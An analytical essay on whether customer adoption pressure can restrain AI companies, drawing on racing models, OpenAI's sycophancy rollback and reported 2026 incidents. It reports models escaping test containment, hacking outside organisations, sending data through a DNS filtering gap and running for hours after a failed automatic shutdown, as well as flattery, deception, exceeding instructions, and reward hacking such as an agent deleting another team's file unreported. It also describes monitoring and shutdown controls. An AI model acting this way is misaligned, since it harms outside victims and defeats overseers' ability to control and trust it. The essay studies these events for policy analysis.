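*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines whether fear of losing the whole market could restrain two rival companies. In its model, safety research advances at a fixed speed, and a disaster becomes possible once the leading company gets ahead of it. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits, the most severe form market rejection can take. The companies race if the risk is low, hold back if it is high, and could do either in between.

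Two competing AI companies might accept a surprisingly large risk of disaster. Suppose their profits grow by 10% a year when both race and by 5% when both keep pace with safety research. If the risk is constant once they pull ahead of that research, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that both earn more by racing unless the risk exceeds about 5% a year. The companies in this example consider only their own lost profits, not the harm to anyone else.

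*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) leaves customers out of the companies' calculations to isolate the effect of the race. In its model, three companies start with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and compete to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months when racing and 69 under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff. The chance of catastrophe is 75% in the race and about 4% under the rule. Requiring every company to use a quarter of its computing power for safety would still leave the chance at about 54%.

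Gan's model suggests how strong customer pressure would have to be to outweigh the prize for winning. It doesn't estimate how likely a catastrophe is, because the 75% is an assumption taken from a scenario. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that dividing the same resources among more companies shifts spending from safety to speed. Above a certain market size, companies race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good.

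There is a little experimental evidence for this kind of behaviour. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simplified race were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind. The players risked far less than a company would, but the result is a reason to worry about developers that are falling behind.

### Dangers that buyers can see

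In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that competition should reduce frequent faults that annoy customers. For example, a company that stopped its models from making things up would gain a large advantage. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, expects much less from competition when a disaster is rare or mainly hurts people other than the customers. Three examples show how much the conditions for pressure from customers' adoption decisions can vary.

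| Condition | A travel company's chatbot gives false advice | Someone makes fake intimate images of a stranger | A model escapes during testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can buyers see the danger? | Usually | Yes, but some want the feature | No |
| Can people trace the harm to a model? | Usually | Often not | Perhaps |
| Are the victims customers? | Yes | No | Mostly not |
| Would the first accident be small enough to learn from? | Yes | Yes, though the victim may suffer badly | Unknown |
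| Does the danger arise after release? | Yes | Yes | No |

Rare faults are hard for any single buyer to detect. If a model fails dangerously once in a million uses, a business that uses it 10,000 times has about a 1% chance of seeing a failure. A developer handling a billion requests would have about 1,000 such failures to find, and if it looked for those failures, it could know far more than its customers.

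Even visible harm may not hurt the developer. In Tsoy's main model, the travel agency takes the blame and the developer loses no reputation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that diffuse, delayed or hard-to-trace harm also weakens companies' safety incentives. Customers also gain little by switching if the alternatives share the same flaw. Choi and colleagues consider this likely because developers build their models in similar ways.

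### Victims who are not customers

Like the pedestrians hit by robotaxis, many people whom AI could harm never chose to use it. For example, a court may buy software that predicts whether an accused person will reoffend, and Askell and colleagues point out that the software's biases are more likely to harm the accused than the court. AI could also harm future generations, who cannot pressure developers by buying from a competitor.

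Some customers want the ability that makes a model dangerous. A fraudster may look for a model that will write convincing lies, and someone making fake intimate images will avoid one that refuses. Daniela Amodei's remark that no one asks for a less safe product is true of most businesses, but not of these buyers. Their demand favours weaker safeguards, much as some experienced Tesla drivers wanted fewer reminders to watch the road.

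Microsoft recognised a similar problem with facial recognition, which governments could use to suppress political speech. It therefore called for regulation that would make its competitors invest in safeguards as well.

### Accidents that are too large or come too early

LeCun's comparison with aircraft depends on AI accidents being small enough to recover from. A plane crash can kill hundreds of people, but engineers can still investigate it and airlines can still buy better planes. After an AI catastrophe, that kind of correction might not be possible. Choi and colleagues' model assumes that a company can withdraw an unsafe AI system and prevent any further harm, which would be impossible if the system had copied itself elsewhere or someone had already used it to make a weapon.

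OpenAI accepts that learning from releases works poorly if AI improves in a sudden jump, and it initially withheld its GPT-2 model when it expected such a jump. Askell and colleagues add that rapid progress could outrun courts and regulators even without a jump. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months of the 18-month race. A business with a yearly contract might not be able to change supplier in that time.

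However, a company can release AI gradually without releasing every system to the public. OpenAI says it may test dangerous systems in controlled settings or limit them to trusted users. This would reduce the danger to the public, but fewer customers would be able to find faults.

Some harm could occur before a model has any customers. Trout gives the example of a model escaping to other servers during testing and committing several serious cybercrimes. Customers can't refuse to buy a model that is not on sale, and what they pay for the current model may help fund the next one. They could leave after the incident, and investors who knew about the risk could withdraw money sooner, but only if the company is open about its internal work. Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to show restraint, because one company can build a larger lead before the other responds.

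### Testing, insurance and large buyers

Daniela Amodei's analogy is weakest on independent testing, because the best-known crash-test ratings come from organisations that do not sell cars, such as IIHS and NHTSA. Outside testers could also help buyers compare AI models, but only on dangers they know how to measure. A crash test recreates a familiar kind of accident, while a tester may not know which situation would make an AI model dangerous.

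Companies may also prefer not to compete on safety. Fortune (2026) reports that airlines avoided advertisements showing mountains, night flights or maintenance work, in case they made people think of crashes. Glen Winn, an aviation security expert, said the industry stopped using the word "safe" after a bomb killed 270 people on Pan Am Flight 103 and on the ground in 1988. Airlines still became very safe, so customers comparing safety claims can't have been the main cause.

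Large businesses are better placed than individuals to demand safety. They can employ specialists to assess products, as hospitals do when buying scanners, and write requirements into contracts. Smaller customers benefit when a developer improves the model that everyone uses. But each large buyer also benefits if another pays for the improvement, and none has much reason to pay to protect strangers.

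Insurance could make companies take rare disasters into account. Suppose a company has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $20 billion in damage. An insurer would need to charge at least $20 million a year to cover it. If a safeguard halved the risk and the insurer lowered the price to match, the company would save $10 million a year, even before an accident. But the insurer would need to be able to check the safeguard. Trout also acknowledges that insurers have sometimes underpriced policies to win business or helped clients hide information.

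In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one participant suggested that developers form a mutual, an insurance company owned by its customers, through which they could police each other, set minimum standards and share safety research. Trout also favours a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, but expects one to form only if the law requires companies to insure against catastrophes, in which case the market pressure would come from regulation.

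### Would a limited disaster bring reform?

AI can become safe in the way aircraft did only if the early accidents are survivable and teach the right lessons. There is some precedent for this. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the Three Mile Island accident, and Pennsylvania tightened its guidance on automated vehicles after Uber's crash in Arizona. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies hold back when the risk is high enough, so an accident that convinced them of the danger could end a race.

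Trout discusses the possibility of an "AI Three Mile Island" that would damage the reputation of the whole industry. Every company would have a reason to prevent such an accident, but each would bear only part of the loss. If the accident would cost three companies 10 billion each, a company that could prevent it for 15 billion would not pay to do so, even though the three would lose 30 billion in total.

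After an AI accident that did modest damage, companies might also wrongly conclude that they could survive the next one. Arizona kept its permissive rules after Elaine Herzberg's death, and Uber and Cruise could show only that their new software would have handled the crashes they already knew about. Reform may also come too late. California adopted its new robotaxi rules almost 31 months after the Cruise crash, while the whole race in Gan's scenario lasts 18 months.

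Some industry leaders have called for restraint without waiting for a disaster. In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed slowing frontier development so that safety research could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon backed the proposal. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies from competition. On 29 September, Nvidia and five leading AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan notes that the accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so each company would still gain as much as before by going faster.

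## What users, buyers and companies did after AI failures, 2025 to 2026

In April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing an update to ChatGPT four days after starting to release it, because the new version flattered users. In September 2026, the company stopped training its most capable models for 11 days after one of them got around the barriers keeping it off the internet. During that pause, it cancelled a model it had planned to release in October. ChatGPT's users could see what was wrong with the update and complain, but they had never used the models in the other two cases, so they could not have forced OpenAI to act by abandoning them.

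### The update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it far too agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also fuelled people's anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported that it had supported delusions. People were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, so its behaviour was a safety problem as well as an irritation.

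The fault came partly from trying to give users what they liked. To refine a model, OpenAI has it write responses, scores them on several measures, and adjusts the model to produce high-scoring responses more often. The April update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this change, combined with others, reduced the influence of its main score, which had limited flattery.

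A simplified version of the calculation shows how that can happen:

score = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval

Here w is the weight on users' approval. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. When w is 0.1, the candid answer has the higher combined score, 0.77 to 0.63. When w is 0.4, the flattering answer does, 0.72 to 0.68, so training pushes the model towards flattery even though nobody at the company wanted that.

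Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI's pre-launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy, the company's term for excessive flattery and agreement. It released the update because users had responded well, and later said this was the wrong decision.

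Users contributed to both the mistake and its correction. OpenAI spent the weekend after the release studying their feedback and its own data. It changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. VentureBeat reported complaints from users, AI experts and former executives. OpenAI did not mention an order from a regulator in its account, and four days would have given a regulator very little time to issue one.

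Tesla took more than six years to recall Autopilot after the NTSB's recommendations. But OpenAI's correction was unusually easy, because the company still had the old version and could restore it for everyone in about 24 hours. Even a small threat to a company's business can justify a precaution that easy. The episode is much weaker evidence about whether users could make OpenAI accept an expensive safeguard.

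It is also unclear whether OpenAI lost any users over the update. The backlash consisted of complaints, and there is no published evidence that people stopped using the product. The change in safety practice is clearer. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and would block a launch over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if users liked the model in trials. That gives its experts a way to stop a popular but harmful update. To find out whether people became safer, researchers would need to compare harm among users before and after the change rather than rely on high approval scores.

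In its first response, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help users who enjoy flattery at first and regret it later. It may not help someone whose delusions the model confirms, because that person could remain satisfied for months. It also doesn't count the satisfaction of relatives or anyone else who suffers from the user's decisions.

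### Failures before the models went on sale

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had reduced some safeguards to measure their full ability. The models were working as agents, using software tools to carry out tasks. They got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that they were looking for the answers to the test.

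The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the agents reached the internet through an internal service that OpenAI used to supply software components. The agents could write files to the service, and they also used it to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

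TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* describes several other incidents that came to light by late September.

| What OpenAI's models did | Who was exposed | Known consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Got around restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics site in June | The Australian government and possibly patients | OpenAI found no evidence of access to individual patients' records |
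| Attacked Hugging Face in July | Hugging Face and others | Compromised accounts across four services |
| Used developer keys found online to get data from the US Census Bureau | The bureau and the keys' owners | No theft of confidential federal records |
| Published a researcher's access token while trying to cheat on a mathematical task | The researcher and OpenAI | A credential became public |

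The outside organisations were like pedestrians hit by a robotaxi. Cancelling an OpenAI subscription, if they had one, would not have protected them from a model in the company's laboratory. They could complain to the authorities or sue, and the Senate began investigating the Hugging Face breach.

The Australian authorities heard about the June breach only in September, and until then OpenAI's customers did not know about it and could not respond. OpenAI may have discovered the breach late, in which case it was not concealing it.

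Switching to a competitor would not obviously have solved the problem. TechSpot reports that Anthropic's agents also escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Meta has disclosed a similar incident.

### Two pauses in training

In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the pause mainly to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

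OpenAI also tightened its monitoring. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the new system was designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff could not confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false, they had to stop the work.

On 20 September, a model training on search tasks found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates internet names into numerical addresses. It used the gap to send a question to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model kept running for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI detected the problem faster than its August target but took far longer than an hour to stop the model.

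The second pause covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models and lasted until 1 October. As with Waymo's recall for construction zones, the company's first correction had not been enough. OpenAI added two independent barriers to block the route the model had used. It also decided to abandon that model's training and start a new run with more work on alignment, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend.

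OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the controls it now uses. 日本時事新聞 describes three stages in a model's development:

- **Research:** OpenAI trains frontier models without internet access and relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Its strongest models repeatedly try to break out so that staff can find weaknesses.
- **Use by employees:** The model can reach the internet, internal messages and OpenAI's source code, so the company first tests its alignment and whether people can monitor it.
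- **Release to customers:** OpenAI runs more safety tests, including outside tests for the most capable models, and later looks for misuse across accounts.

A central system called Control Room can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That is much shorter than the two and a half hours in September, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 35 seconds start with the order, and in September the model kept running even after a person had acknowledged the alert. OpenAI also now stops the work automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet, which may be the more important improvement.

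These changes to safety practice are substantial, but it is too soon to say whether they have reduced harm, particularly since OpenAI's better monitoring could also uncover more incidents. A fair comparison would count serious escapes relative to the amount of research the models do, using the same standard of detection before and after the changes.

### The model OpenAI did not sell

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception, and it would go beyond its assigned task without checking back for instructions. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reported that the company's researchers had raised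 the concerns during testing.

Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that people had expected the model to be much better at completing tasks without human help. By cancelling it, OpenAI was therefore giving up a selling point. But a business that lets an agent work unsupervised also needs it to stay within its instructions and report honestly what it has done.

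This makes the cancelled release better evidence for adoption pressure than the pauses. OpenAI could predict that some customers would reject GPT-6.1 Astra if it lied to them or used their apps without permission, although customers had not rejected it. The prospect of losing business can influence a company before anyone outside has seen the product, as when a carmaker finds bad brakes on its test track.

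Cancelling the release also hurt OpenAI less than it would have hurt a company with nothing else to sell. OpenAI lost some time and a planned product, but its customers still had a capable model. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other models the week before, and it released a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

The decision protected the public from that danger. It is less clear whether the replacement is safer. GPT-6.2 Astra did well in outside tests of cheating, but GPT-6.1 Astra's failings were deception and exceeding its instructions, which only partly overlap with cheating. A proper comparison would require testing both models in the same way.

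### Why OpenAI held back

OpenAI's September pause was not a response to public anger about the escape, because OpenAI stopped the work on the day it happened and announced the pause days later. OpenAI may still have been worried about its reputation after the Hugging Face attack, since a second attack on another company could have frightened businesses that were deciding whether to let its agents use their email, code and customer records.

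OpenAI also had reasons to act that did not depend on customers. The July agents had compromised its own systems, and another model had exposed a researcher's credentials. A company would want to prevent such damage even if it expected no bad publicity.

Legal pressure is another plausible cause of OpenAI's caution. The Senate was investigating, and further attacks could have led outsiders to sue. OpenAI's published governance framework links its safety practices to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI says some of its internal practices go beyond current legal requirements. None of the reports on the pauses or the cancelled release mentions an order from an authority, so legal pressure could be an underlying cause without being the immediate one.

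Staff mattered too, at least with GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI's researchers found the fault and raised it. The company's disclosure policy lets any employee propose making an incident public, and an internal safety group settles disagreements. At Cruise, more than 100 employees knew that the company's car had dragged a pedestrian while Cruise was telling reporters that the car had stopped. OpenAI's policy gives employees in that position a formal way to object, although the final decision remains inside the company.

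OpenAI may also have acted out of conviction. It called the July incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) noted that Sam Altman had joined the September calls for slower development. Such statements are easy to make, and a company may use them to improve its image. Stopping its best models for 11 days is stronger evidence of conviction because the company had to give something up.

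eWeek reports that OpenAI's extra safety measures increased the computing needed for development by 20%, and that the company did not plan to pass the cost of monitoring directly to customers. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion, so that 20% more computing costs $200 million. If the safeguards lower the chance of a serious incident by five percentage points, they pay for themselves only if such an incident would cost the company more than $4 billion. If the expected loss is smaller, the company needs a legal requirement or a genuine concern for other people to justify the expense.

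Customers may even push companies to be less cautious. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that chatbot subscribers had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The few who sued don't represent all customers, and their complaint was about competition, not a wish for dangerous models. But the lawsuit shows that holding back can bring legal trouble as well as lost sales.

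The available evidence doesn't show exactly how much each of these causes contributed, but it suggests that lost customers played at most a small part in the pauses. Fear of losing customers in future is a more credible motive for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI was about to sell it.

### Do buyers choose models that cheat less?

For adoption pressure to work well, buyers need to be able to compare models, but most public safety data comes from the developers themselves. On 1 December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of independent results. According to InternetUA, one of its aims is to help businesses assess the risks of using particular models.

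One of Gray Swan's tests measures reward hacking, in which an agent finds a shortcut to a good score instead of doing the job properly. Gray Swan uses 25 scenarios in 11 software environments and runs each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

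| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Differences this large could matter to a business. Suppose an agent carries out 1,000 tasks a month, cheats as often as it did in the tests, and causes $50 of damage each time it cheats. Cheating would cost about $400 a month with GPT-6.2 Astra and $4,000 with Gemini 4 Neon. Even if Gemini 4 Neon were $2,000 a month cheaper to run, GPT-6.2 Astra would cost the business less overall.

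But the business has to notice the damage. If it discovered only one cheat in ten, the apparent difference would shrink from $3,600 to $360, and the business would choose the cheaper model. The same could happen if most of the damage fell on someone else, like the team that lost its file.

Cheating is hard for researchers to detect, and would be even harder for an ordinary customer. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it had found cheating in all its capability evaluations. A Chinese article, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), gives some details about five models that the institute tested on hacking tasks. The models searched the internet for existing solutions or attacked systems that were not part of the task, among other things. Neither asking the models nor reading their written reasoning revealed every case.

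A company's rank in one set of tests may not last. In the institute's tests, OpenAI's models tried to cheat in 11.4% to 14.1% of runs, compared with 7.8% and 9.1% for Anthropic's. By December, OpenAI's newest models had lower rates than Anthropic's in Gray Swan's tests. OpenAI may have improved, but the two sets of results can't be used to measure how much because the models and tasks were different.

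A model can also be safer in one way and worse in another. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly, instead of declining to answer. A few weeks earlier, the figures were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The company with the lowest cheating rate therefore had the model with the highest rate of wrong guesses of these four. A hospital that needs facts might reasonably choose a different model from a software company that needs an agent to manage its files.

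A buyer who compares models by guessing rate alone can choose the one that gives more wrong answers, because the rate covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly. A model that answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest gives about 12 wrong answers. One that answers 70 correctly and guesses on 50% of the rest gives 15, despite its lower guessing rate.

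There is not yet good evidence that buyers reward safer models. Gray Swan published its tracker only in December 2026, so it can't have influenced earlier purchases. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places in the cheating test, and both companies have many business customers. That could mean that businesses prefer agents that follow the rules, or that companies with popular products have more money to spend on safety.

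Researchers could use the tracker for a better study, comparing business spending before and after publication on models with unexpectedly good or bad scores and on models that scored as expected. They would have to account for changes in the models' prices and abilities. Share prices would be less informative for a company such as Google, because investors value its advertising and other businesses as well as its AI.

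### Why worried people keep using AI

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. On 29 September, the day after cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI said it had 1.2 billion weekly users. A year earlier, ChatGPT had more than 800 million. The newer figure covers all of OpenAI's users, not just ChatGPT's, so the comparison may exaggerate the growth, but there is no sign that users left in large numbers after the Hugging Face attack. The newer figure was published too early to show any reaction to the events of late September.

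The poll and the number of users are compatible. The poll covers only Americans, while most of the world's people live elsewhere. People can also find a chatbot useful and still want the industry to slow down.

Leaving ChatGPT would be a poor way for one person to slow AI. If each of the 1.2 billion users mattered equally to OpenAI's decisions, one departure would reduce its user base by less than a billionth. The person would lose all the benefit of the product, and the rest of the industry would carry on. Millions of people leaving together might have more influence, but each would have to believe that enough others would join in. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may therefore do better to ask for a law than to cancel an account.

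AI companies face a similar problem with one another. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI says its pause weakened its competitive position and that a developer holding back alone can fall behind rivals. It has proposed common limits that a company could pass only by showing that its safeguards were adequate, but it has not yet decided where the first limit should be or how a company would show this.

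On the day it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI also argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It has asked governments for safety and security requirements and for measures that "shift incentives". Such rules would protect OpenAI from losing customers to a rival that skipped the same precautions.
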